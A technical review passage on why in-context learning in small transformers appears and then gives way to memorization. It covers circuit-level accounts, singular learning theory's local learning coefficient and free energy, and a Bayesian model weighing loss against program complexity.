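Musat and colleagues provide the clearest formal contrast with a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They can describe its training with 28 coordinates, only four of which grow appreciably. Three of the four make up an induction head. The fourth, δ, measures how strongly the network recalls a token's usual partner directly from the query. In the appendix, they prove that the two circuits affect each other only through the output probabilities. The logits are the sum of an ICL part and a recall part, and changing the induction head's coordinates changes the logits by an amount that doesn't depend on δ.

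Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, which have no fixed partner, and let $f_v$ be how often a common token appears with something other than its usual partner. Once recall is strong, the gradient that trains the induction head is approximately

$$\nabla_{\text{ICL}}L_{\text{with recall}} \approx \left(f_r + (1-f_r)f_v\right)\nabla_{\text{ICL}}L_{\text{without recall}}$$

On common queries with their usual partner, recall has already removed the error, so these queries no longer train copying. On rare queries, recall doesn't change the gradient. On common queries with an unusual partner, recall raises the logit of a wrong token, but in a large vocabulary this hardly changes the ICL gradient. If 20% of queries are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 10% of the time, recall multiplies the ICL gradient by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The proof assumes that a common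 query's usual partner doesn't appear among the irrelevant context tokens, but it can in the experiments because they use only 16 common tokens.

This factor cannot exceed 1, so recall can only delay copying. The same is true in Nguyen and Reddy's model, where memorization slows the learning of the copying circuit. It would also be true in the coopetition model if each strategy had its own copy of the second layer.

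The two views therefore imply different outcomes when ICL is the only workable strategy. If the circuits are independent, copying should form at least as fast as before. Singh and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning labels to images in each context, and training plateaued for a long time. When they fixed the network's second layer to the final weights of an ordinary run, in which CIWL had taken over, ICL formed quickly.

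Those weights might have retained something from the earlier ICL phase, so a repeat of the experiment used second layers from a network trained only on prompts that CIWL could solve and ICL could not. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made ICL possible, but earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the second layer was at first undeveloped and later too specialized. If the two strategies used independent circuits, there would be no reason to expect training on recall to help a network learn to copy.

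Other observations fit both views. For example, ICL never appeared if CIWL had fully formed before the network received ordinary data. Shared parts can explain this, but so can a lack of remaining error for ICL to reduce.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues fits neither view well. They prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, which blocked ICL, and CIWL developed at nearly its usual pace. If the circuits were separate, removing copying should leave more error to drive the learning of recall, so recall should develop faster. The coopetition equations also predict faster recall. In the run above, setting p to zero would bring recall to half strength by about step 70 instead of step 145. ICL seems to hold CIWL back less than the model predicts.

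### Where the memory is

The separation that Musat and colleagues prove depends partly on their architecture. They fix what each attention head can write and give every head its own subspace, and their recall circuit bypasses attention. Ablations of the trained network confirmed the division. With only the three induction coordinates, accuracy on rare tokens was 75%, compared with 77% for the whole network. Recall accuracy was 99% with only δ but 22% with the whole network, so circuits that share no weights can still interfere at the output.

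Singh and colleagues found a similar direct path from query to output in their network, but removing it lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 96.7%. Their network had to store 12,800 classes using 64-dimensional vectors, whereas each of the 16 common tokens in the other network had its own direction. This may be why that network stored its associations in attention and Singh and colleagues' network did not. Nguyen and Reddy's network could store them in an MLP, and its threshold closely followed how fast an isolated MLP memorizes. Whether the two strategies share parts may therefore depend on where a network stores its associations.

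The framework of Musat and colleagues also allows circuits to share parts. In a three-layer network, three induction heads can solve the same task, and two of them use the same first-layer coordinate. When the researchers varied the starting weights, the network shifted gradually between learning one of these two heads and learning the other, but switched abruptly between either of them and the third. They interpret this as cooperation between the two circuits that share a part and competition with the third.

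In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two strategies conflict because a transformer has to represent the context and the query's own identity in the same vectors, and it is hard to represent both well. In their Omniglot experiments, networks with strong ICL separated queries according to the labels in the context, while networks with strong IWL separated them according to character class. They also prove that the output of standard softmax attention can't in general be written as the inner product of one vector for the context and another for the query.

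Their alternative architecture, CoQE, encodes the context and the query separately and combines them with such an inner product. With random noise added to its outputs during training, it reached 91% on the ICL test and 89% on the IWL test. Without the noise, IWL rose to 99.6% and ICL fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so separate encoding was not enough to preserve ICL. Chen and colleagues observed that, without noise, the context encoder stopped adapting to the context and the network fell back on fixed vectors for each class. Recall can evidently displace copying even when the architecture keeps the two kinds of information apart. Competition through the loss explains this more easily than a shared representation does.

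## Singular learning theory and the transient ridge solution

The accounts so far explain the loss of ICL by how particular circuits work. Carroll and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on those details. They apply it to the change from ridge regression, which generalizes, to dMMSE, which memorizes, in networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks. They call this pattern transient ridge.

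dMMSE has the lower training loss, so it is puzzling that networks learn ridge first. Panwar and colleagues, who saw this pattern before Carroll and colleagues, suggested that networks are biased towards simple solutions, but a fixed bias can't explain why ridge then disappears. Carroll and colleagues propose that loss matters more, relative to simplicity, as training goes on. They take this idea and their measure of simplicity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe.

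### Singular models and the learning coefficient

In a regular statistical model, such as a straight line fitted by its slope and intercept, every setting of the parameters gives a different prediction rule, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from its minimum. A model is singular if either condition fails, and in neural networks both do. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. If the correct output is x, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), so the weights can move along this curve without changing the function. The weights of large networks can change in many such ways, so the number of weights overstates how complex a trained network is.

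Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead measure complexity by how precisely the weights must be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. The flatter minimum is the simpler solution because w can vary more before the loss exceeds ε. In a regular model, λ is half the number of weights. In the example with ab = 1, only movement across the curve raises the loss, so λ is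 1/2 instead of 1.

The LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrated this with a one-weight model, $f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16, so the lookup table is the simpler solution for this model. Similarly, ridge regression may not be a simple solution for a transformer, even though its formula is short.

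### Estimating the LLC

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network. For all others, researchers estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

The average is over weights w sampled with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2)$. A larger nβ concentrates the samples on weights with low loss, and the term with γ keeps them close to $w^*$. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the estimate is 1/4.

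To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small gradient steps from $w^*$ and adds random noise to each. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. For ordinary nonlinear networks, they recommend comparing only estimates made with the same settings. The step size matters most, since small steps can lead to underestimates and large ones can make the sampler unstable. If the sampler moves into a region of lower loss, the estimate can be negative.

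### When the favoured solution changes

Bayesian learning gives every setting w of the weights a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL(w)}$, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average negative log-likelihood. The free energy F of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of this product integrated over the region, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability.

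Suppose the lowest loss in a region is L. Weights whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the total. What remains is about $e^{-nL}$ times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Now compare a region around ridge with a region around dMMSE. Let ΔL be the loss of ridge minus that of dMMSE, and let Δλ be the LLC of dMMSE minus that of ridge. The difference in free energy is then

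$$F_{\text{ridge}} - F_{\text{dMMSE}} \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log n$$

If ΔL and Δλ are both positive, ridge has the lower free energy at first, because the complexity term is larger. But that term grows only as log n, while the loss term grows in proportion to n, so dMMSE eventually takes over. The change comes when the two terms are equal:

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

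For Δλ = 20 and ΔL = 0.01, the ratio is 2,000, and the change is sharp and occurs at n ≈ 19,800. The ridge region is about 1,100 times as probable as the dMMSE region at n = 19,000, but by n = 21,000 the dMMSE region is about 57,000 times as probable as the ridge region.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) checked this kind of prediction in a network small enough for its posterior to be sampled. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions. In one solution, its weight vectors form a pentagon and represent five inputs, and in another they form a hexagon and represent all six. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its LLC is higher by 1.5, so the formula predicts that the posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term for the prior,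 which favours small weights and therefore the pentagon. This raised the prediction to 601, and the shift in their samples occurred between 600 and 700. The theory predicted the shift well, but only with the constant term, which Carroll and colleagues assume cancels out.

### Low, intermediate and high task diversity

The loss gap ΔL shrinks as the number of tasks K grows. Carroll and colleagues also expect the LLC of dMMSE to rise, because the network has more tasks to store, while the LLC of ridge should stay the same. The table illustrates the consequences with an invented rule in which each doubling of K halves ΔL and adds 20 to Δλ.

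| Training tasks K | ΔL | Δλ | Value of n at which dMMSE takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | −20 | ridge is never favoured |
| 64 | 0.01 | 20 | 19,800 |
| 128 | 0.005 | 40 | 91,400 |
| 256 | 0.0025 | 60 | 303,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.000625 | 100 | 2.35 million |

At K = 16, dMMSE is simpler and more accurate than ridge, so a learner should go straight to it. From K = 64 upwards, the learner should reach ridge first and dMMSE later. If training stopped at n = 1 million, the learner with 1,024 tasks would still be at ridge. In this theory, a larger K can delay memorization but never prevent it.

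### The path through ridge

To look for these three patterns, Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on tasks with d = 8, N = 16 and noise variance 0.125. They used 24 levels of task diversity, from K = 1 to K = 32,768 plus an unlimited supply of tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, without weight decay. All the networks started from the same weights, and the main results come from one run per value of K. The task sets were nested, so every network trained on the first task and the researchers could compare all of them on it.

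For this comparison, they recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences from the shared task at 2,203 points in training. With 16 predictions per sequence, each snapshot is a list of 8,192 numbers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the snapshots of all the networks together. The first component mostly followed progress on the shared task. The second followed the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although the researchers hadn't included either predictor in the analysis. This second component depended most on predictions made after two to four examples, where ridge and dMMSE differ strongly.

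On a plot of these two components, networks trained on few tasks moved directly to dMMSE. As K increased, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Above the task-diversity threshold, the networks went to ridge and stayed there.

Such plots need careful interpretation, because the method produces smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. The two components also captured only 27.5% of the variance, and the shapes changed when the researchers spaced the snapshots differently. They trust the turn towards dMMSE because it coincided with the lowest loss on new tasks, which they measured separately.

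| Training tasks K | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

The turn came later with more tasks, as the theory predicts, but not smoothly. The step at which it occurred nearly tripled between K = 46 and K = 64. The learning rate also rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps and was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so the later turns took even more training than the step counts suggest.

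The threshold lay between 128 and 362 tasks, far below the thousands that Raventós and colleagues found. Carroll and colleagues caution against comparing some of these results directly, because their own networks were shallower and wider. Three smaller versions of their transformer showed the same overall pattern.

### What the complexity estimates showed

An idealized predictor has no weights and therefore no LLC, so Carroll and colleagues used fully trained networks as substitutes. Networks trained on few tasks represented dMMSE, and those trained on very many represented ridge. The networks' losses were close to those of the ideal predictors, and the loss gap shrank with K as expected.

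The LLC estimates also followed the expected pattern at first. For small K, the LLC of the memorizing networks was below that of ridge. It rose with K and passed the ridge value at about the diversity where transience began. The location of this crossing is the main evidence for the explanation, because a theory based on loss alone doesn't explain why the crossing happens there.

But the estimates stopped rising above K = 32. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the networks may have learned only an incomplete version of dMMSE. If the plateau is real, the later turns between K = 32 and K = 128 must come from the shrinking loss gap alone. No network reached dMMSE above the threshold, so dMMSE's LLC there is unknown. The claim that dMMSE is much more complex than ridge at high K is therefore untested.

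The sampler adds further uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps from each network, discarded the first 2,500 steps, and chose settings for which the estimate barely depended on the step size. Most chains were still far from converged by one standard test. They set this result aside because the remaining drift was small, below 2% in 22 of the 25 cases they examined. The worst cases included the final networks with few tasks, which represent dMMSE. Lau and colleagues report that stopping a chain too early tends to give an underestimate, so the true crossing could be at a lower K. Carroll and colleagues also set γ to 0.01, whereas Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 when there are problems with the chains. A lower γ lets the sampler move further from the solution it is supposed to measure.

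Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. If a network moves from a simple solution to a complex one, its LLC should rise around the turn. The LLC did spike there for some of the smaller intermediate values of K. For larger ones, the spike was weak or absent, although the LLC still ended above that of the network with unlimited tasks. In these runs, the turn coincided with a fall in the LLC that affected every network and may have hidden the spike. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier found that many weights in a similar transformer collapse towards zero during such a fall.

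### From the posterior to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but the networks were trained by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order of events. They suppose that training follows a similar, unknown principle that depends mainly on loss and LLC.

The formula does not fit the published numbers if n is read more literally, as the number of training sequences. At K = 64, the turn came after 9,200 steps, or about 9.4 million sequences, which makes n/log n about 590,000. The loss gap at this K is large. Ridge cannot determine an eight-component vector from fewer than eight examples, and after m examples the undetermined directions alone add 8 − m to its squared error. The memorizing predictor only has to recognize which of 64 tasks it has been given, and four examples are nearly always enough. The predictions made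 after four to seven examples therefore contribute about (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/16, or 0.6, to the average gap.

Even with a gap of 0.5, Δλ would have to be about 290,000, far larger than the estimates can have been. At nβ = 30, an LLC of 290,000 would require the perturbed networks to have a squared error almost 10,000 higher than the trained one, but a network that always outputs zero has an error of only about 8. With Δλ = 20 and the same gap, the posterior would leave the ridge solution after about 215 sequences, less than a quarter of one training step. Converting squared error to log-likelihood makes the gap larger and the mismatch worse.

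So gradient descent stays near ridge far longer than the formula allows, unless the true LLCs are vastly larger than the estimates. One reason may be that a posterior can shift its probability between distant regions as n grows, while gradient descent has to move from one to the other. Chen and colleagues saw this difference in their small network, where they confirmed the change from pentagon to hexagon in the posterior but never saw it when they trained the network by gradient descent. They propose that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that some Bayesian transitions never happen in training. Most of the transitions they saw in training fitted this hypothesis, and the analysis was inconclusive for two.

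The formula also assumes that each solution is a local minimum of the loss, which Carroll and colleagues did not establish for ridge at finite K. A network that drifts away from ridge under gradient descent may never have been at a minimum. Its slow departure could then reflect a shallow slope in the loss instead of a balance between loss and complexity. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the solutions governing the path of training may not be the ones where the networks end up.

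Later work has partly strengthened the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points to a derivation by Khan and Rue in which stochastic gradient descent approximates a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise at small learning rates, and finds that it is pulled towards the more singular parts of a set of minima. This supports the idea that noisy training favours solutions with a low LLC. But the minima in such a set all have the same loss, so the result does not show when a learner would give up simplicity for accuracy. The result also does not cover networks with non-analytic activation functions, such as the widely used ReLU.

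*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites Carroll and colleagues among the evidence for a link between singular learning theory and gradient descent, but still calls the link conjectural.

### Why ridge lasts above the threshold

According to the free-energy formula, dMMSE should replace ridge at every finite K if training continues long enough. In the experiments, however, networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but don't settle on one.

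The networks may be unable to represent dMMSE well enough for it to beat ridge. The slightly lower threshold in the smaller networks gives this idea some support. But 256 tasks with eight components each amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights. It must also use some of those weights to compare the stored tasks with the prompt, however.

Training may also have been too short, since the networks with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving very slowly when it ended. However, the turn near the threshold came at around step 30,000, which left another 120,000 steps for memorization to take over.

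Another possibility is that the networks lost the ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the point where the turn would fall within the general decline in LLC, and a new solution may be hard to form once a network's weights have collapsed. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing this in future work by preventing the collapse. Finally, training may not follow the Bayesian pattern at high K. The missing change to dMMSE would then resemble the missing change from pentagon to hexagon, which occurs in the posterior but not under gradient descent.

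## A Bayesian model that weighs loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues could not say how complex dMMSE would be for a network that never learns it. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the complexity of the two ideal predictors as computer programs. For each task diversity K and training time t, their model gives the probability that a network behaves like the memorizing predictor, without using the network's weights.

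### Rational analysis

The approach comes from rational analysis, which John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. Rational analysis explains behaviour as the best adaptation to its environment that a learner can make, given its goal and its limits. For a neural network, the environment is the training data, the goal is the training objective, and the limits are the biases of the architecture and the optimizer. This kind of explanation does not specify how the weights change, so it can cover networks whose circuits have little in common. For example, one of the tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues study needs only a one-layer transformer without an induction head, yet generalization is still transient on that task.

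That task is a simpler version of the Markov chain setting. Each of K urns holds balls of d types in its own proportions, with all possible proportions equally likely. A prompt lists N balls drawn with replacement from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorizing predictor compares the prompt's counts of each type with the K urns from training. The generalizing predictor adds one to each count before turning the counts into proportions, as in the Markov chain example.

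The other two settings are linear regression and item-label classification. In classification, noise distorts an item each time it appears, so the query never exactly matches its copy in the context. This gives recall an advantage, because it compares the noisy query with a clean stored item, while copying compares two noisy items.

### Bayesian inference at two levels

The memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G already use Bayesian inference within a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues add a second level, at which training compares M and G as two hypotheses about the training data. The model's prediction for a prompt s is an average of the two:

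$$h(s) = p\,M(s) + (1-p)\,G(s), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Here p is the probability of M after training, and η is the log odds of M against G. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 3 the weight on M is 0.95.

By Bayes' rule, η is the sum of the log Bayes factor and the log prior odds. The Bayes factor compares how probable the training data is under each predictor, and the prior odds express any bias the network had toward one predictor before training.

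### Deriving the log-odds

As before, ΔL(K) is the average training loss of the generalizing predictor minus that of the memorizing one. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, an ideal learner has evidence of tΔL(K) in favour of M after seeing t sequences.

Networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would. The first assumption is therefore that the loss falls as a power law, as it does in many measurements of neural network training:

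$$L(t) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{t^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5, for example, the network has to train four times as long to halve its remaining excess loss. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the excess loss over t steps and divide by the loss of a predictor Q, which they take as the amount an ideal learner removes in one step. This gives an effective number of training steps:

$$t_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\frac{A}{s^{\alpha}} \approx \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}$$

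Replacing t with $t_{\text{eff}}$ makes the evidence γt^(1−α)ΔL, where the constant γ combines A, $L_Q$ and a factor of 1/(1 − α). The formula requires α to be below 1.

The definition of $t_{\text{eff}}$ contains the predictor's loss, which differs between M and G. If each predictor kept its own value of $t_{\text{eff}}$, multiplying it by $L_Q$ would give the same result for both, and the evidence would cancel. The derivation works only because γ is a single constant for both predictors and all values of K. The power of t is therefore better seen as a plausible form to test than as a consequence of the scaling law.

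The second assumption is that networks prefer simple solutions. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Let S be this length for a predictor. A standard simplicity prior gives the predictor a probability proportional to $2^{-S}$, so each extra bit halves it. Wurgaft and colleagues raise S to a power β to allow for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The prior becomes $2^{-S^{\beta}}$, and the log-odds are

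$$\eta(t,K) = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K) - \log 2\,\left(S_M(K)^{\beta} - S_G^{\beta}\right)$$

The prior odds against memorizing depend strongly on the exponent β. Suppose that G compresses to 4,000 bits and that each stored task adds 200 bits, so that M takes 16,800 bits at K = 64. With β = 1, the odds are 2^12,800 to 1. With β = 0.3, the bit counts raised to the power β are 18.5 for M and 12.0 for G, and the odds are only about 89 to 1.

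The complexity term does not depend on t, whereas in the free-energy formula it grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Both formulas favor the simpler predictor early and the more accurate one later.

### Complexity from file compressors

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of any compressed file gives an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues bundle the Python code with the arrays it needs, such as the table of all K urns for the memorizing predictor. They remove comments and extra whitespace, store each array as differences between successive numbers, and run four standard compressors (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd). They use the smallest compressed size as their estimate of S.

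Random task vectors barely compress, so S for the memorizing predictor grows roughly in proportion to K, while S for the generalizing predictor stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues had expected the same pattern for the LLC.

Compressed size does not measure how hard an operation is for a transformer. The estimate leaves out external libraries such as PyTorch because both predictors call them, so an operation that takes one line of code adds little to the estimated complexity even if a network would need several layers to carry it out. The estimate also counts the stored arrays at full numerical precision, although a network may need only a rough version of each task.

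This caused a visible failure in classification. With 16-dimensional items and few training tasks, the two programs have about the same compressed size and similar losses, so the model does not strongly favour either, but the transformers memorized. Storing a few items is evidently much easier for a transformer than learning to copy, as the slow formation of induction heads would suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues improved the fit by multiplying the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in the three affected conditions, though the model still gave too little weight to memorizing at some low values of K.

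### Does next-token training penalize complexity?

The simplicity prior is an assumption about networks. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that a preference for simple models is already part of the training objective. Their argument uses prequential coding, a way to compress a sequence by predicting each element from the ones before it. An element that had probability q costs −log₂ q bits, and the total is

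$$\text{code length} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

This is the same quantity as the next-token loss, summed over the sequence.

If the first eight balls drawn from an urn with two types of ball are all red, the generalizing predictor gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so encoding the balls takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. A model fitted afterwards, "always red", would encode the same balls in zero bits, so all 3.17 bits come from having to learn that model from the data. A learner that needs more examples to reach a good model uses more of these extra bits, and complex models usually need more examples. Minimizing the next-token loss therefore penalizes both the errors and the complexity of the model that the network infers from the context.

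To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same transformer design with two objectives. One version predicted outputs for new inputs, as usual. The other predicted outputs for inputs that had already appeared in the context, which rewards only a close fit to the examples. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short contexts, the usual objective generalized better in every task, especially the harder ones. With long contexts, the two versions performed equally well. When the researchers made the networks express their inferred models as polynomials, the version trained on past inputs used high-order terms to fit the noise.

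In Mastermind, the preference for simplicity made the transformer underfit when data was plentiful, and a separate network trained by gradient descent on each dataset did better. GPT-4, prompted with Mastermind examples, did worse than a baseline that only predicted how often each label occurred. The objective thus favours learners that compress their training tasks well, but it does not guarantee that they will compress a new kind of task.

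Wurgaft and colleagues cite the work of Elmoznino and colleagues as independent support for a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but the two arguments concern different kinds of complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues consider the complexity of the model that a network infers from one prompt. In transience, the relevant complexity is that of the predictor in the weights, which may include a list of K tasks. The next-token loss does not penalize that list, and the memorizing predictor minimizes this loss.

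A complete code would also have to include the learner, as Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge. Under such a code, memorizing becomes worthwhile once it saves more bits on the data than it takes to store the tasks. In the example with K = 64, M takes 12,800 more bits than G. If ΔL is 0.1, memorizing saves 0.144 bits per sequence and becomes worthwhile after about 89,000 sequences. This calculation is the log-odds formula with α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 1. But training on the next-token loss alone does not penalize storage, so the penalty still has to come from a bias of the network or the optimizer.

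### When memorizing takes over

The switch comes when η = 0. Solving for t gives

$$t^*(K) = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\left(S_M(K)^{\beta} - S_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

As in the free-energy account, more tasks widen the complexity gap and shrink the loss gap. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues show that the memorizing predictor's loss rises with K, because a short sequence often doesn't identify which of many stored chains produced it.

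The table uses the program sizes above with γ = 1 and β = 0.3. All the values are invented for illustration. In the main case, α is 0.5 and ΔL halves whenever K quadruples. The last two columns each change one of these assumptions.

| Training tasks K | ΔL | Switching time t\* | t\* if ΔL stays at 0.2 | t\* if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2 | 65 | 65 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 2,020 | 504 | 45 |
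| 256 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | 577,000 | 9,000 | 760 |

In the main case, the switching time grows by a factor of about 8,900 as K grows by a factor of 64. The other columns show how much of this growth comes from the shrinking loss gap and how much from slow learning. Without either one, the last fourfold increase in K raises the switching time less than fourfold.

For large K, if ΔL falls as $K^{-q}$, the switching time grows as

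$$t^* \sim K^{(\beta+q)/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the main case, the exponent is (0.3 + 0.5)/0.5, or 1.6. Growth is faster than linear only if β + q is greater than 1 − α, so the superlinear growth that Wurgaft and colleagues predict depends on the fitted exponents and the measured loss gap.

As ΔL approaches zero, t\* approaches infinity, so a network would keep generalizing however long it trained. For regression and the urn task, ΔL is positive at any finite K, so the switching time is finite but can be far longer than any practical training run. The task-diversity threshold is the value of K at which t\* equals the length of training. In the illustration, the threshold would be between 256 and 1,024 tasks for a network trained for 100,000 steps, and above 1,024 for one trained for a million steps.

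Classification could behave differently because the memorizing predictor does not use the context. It has to match the noisy query against all K stored items, while the copying predictor only has to search the N items in the prompt. With enough stored items, copying can have the lower loss, which makes ΔL negative. If copying is also simpler, the model predicts no switch.

For a fixed K, the formula makes η linear in t^(1−α), so p follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against t^(1−α). In the main case at K = 64, the weight on memorizing is 0.01 at the start, 0.09 or 0.10 after 500 steps, 0.50 after 2,020 and 0.93 after 5,000. The change is much more gradual than in the free-energy example, where almost all the probability moved within a tenth of the training time.

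### Fitting the model to transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on all three tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the MLPs. For each combination, they trained 11 networks with K between 4 and 4,096 and recorded their outputs during training. This produced 72 maps, each with K on one axis and t on the other.

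For each map, they calculated ΔL and the program sizes directly and fitted only α, β and γ. They fitted these on 80% of the map by minimizing the difference between the model's predictions and the transformers' outputs, then checked the fit on the remaining 20%. All the prompts came from training tasks.

| Setting | Match with the transformers' outputs (mean over maps) | Correlation of p with relative distance |
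|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The Bayesian model has only three parameters, which is very few for so much data. Park and colleagues had earlier fitted separate mixing weights for every K and t to describe their networks, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these maps. The Bayesian model replaces those weights with a single formula and also gives a reason why they change.

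The R² of 0.97 in regression doesn't by itself show how much the mixing weights contribute. It measures the accuracy of the whole prediction, and much of the variation in the outputs is common to M and G because both estimate the same line from the same examples. The score for M or G alone is needed for comparison. The correlations in the last column test the weights more directly, but they are not independent evidence. Relative distance measures where the outputs lie between M and G, and the model had already been fitted to bring a mixture of M and G as close as possible to those same outputs.

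The held-out points come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate between nearby conditions. The three parameters are also fitted separately for each map, giving 216 fitted values in total, not counting the correction for code size in classification. The fitted β, for instance, falls as the MLPs get wider. A harder test would fit all three parameters in one setting and use the same values to predict results in another.

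The model also does not apply at the start of training. At t = 0, the prior favours G at most values of K, so an untrained network would generalize perfectly. Networks instead first pass through a phase in which they resemble neither predictor. In regression, for example, they may output a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only once some mixture of M and G comes close to the network's outputs. They set the error cutoff by hand, at 10% of the way from the lowest error to the highest for regression and 20% for the other tasks.

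Removing the parameters one at a time tested whether the formula needs all of them. Without β, the penalty on complexity was far too strong. Without α, memorization came much too early. Removing γ also worsened the fit. These ablations rule out the simplest Bayesian learner, which would use every example fully and add a one-bit penalty for every bit of code, but another slowly growing function of t might fit as well as the published form.

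The test of the logistic curve is similar. With α taken from the Bayesian model, logistic curves in t^(1−α) closely matched the relative distance in each run, but each curve had three further parameters of its own. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the second derivative of relative distance is largest at the boundary between the two strategies, as evidence of a rapid change there. They calculated this derivative from the fitted logistic curves, so the rapid change near the midpoint was already part of the fit. (At the exact midpoint of a logistic curve, the second derivative on its own scale is zero, with a peak on either side.)

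The switching time is the most demanding test. In the urn task with eight types and N = 128, Wurgaft and colleagues measured when the relative distance reached 0.5. The runs lasted 100,000 steps for K up to 128, two million for K = 256 and ten million for K = 512. The switching time grew faster than linearly with K, and the formula predicted it well at lower K. At the two largest values of K, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted. Because these conditions were the furthest from the ordinary runs, the evidence for superlinear growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact rate.

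### The dispute over high task diversity

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the task-diversity threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with K = 256 and K = 512, networks that still generalized after 100,000 steps had moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorizing one. Relative distance therefore kept rising, and they expect every network to turn away from ridge if trained long enough.

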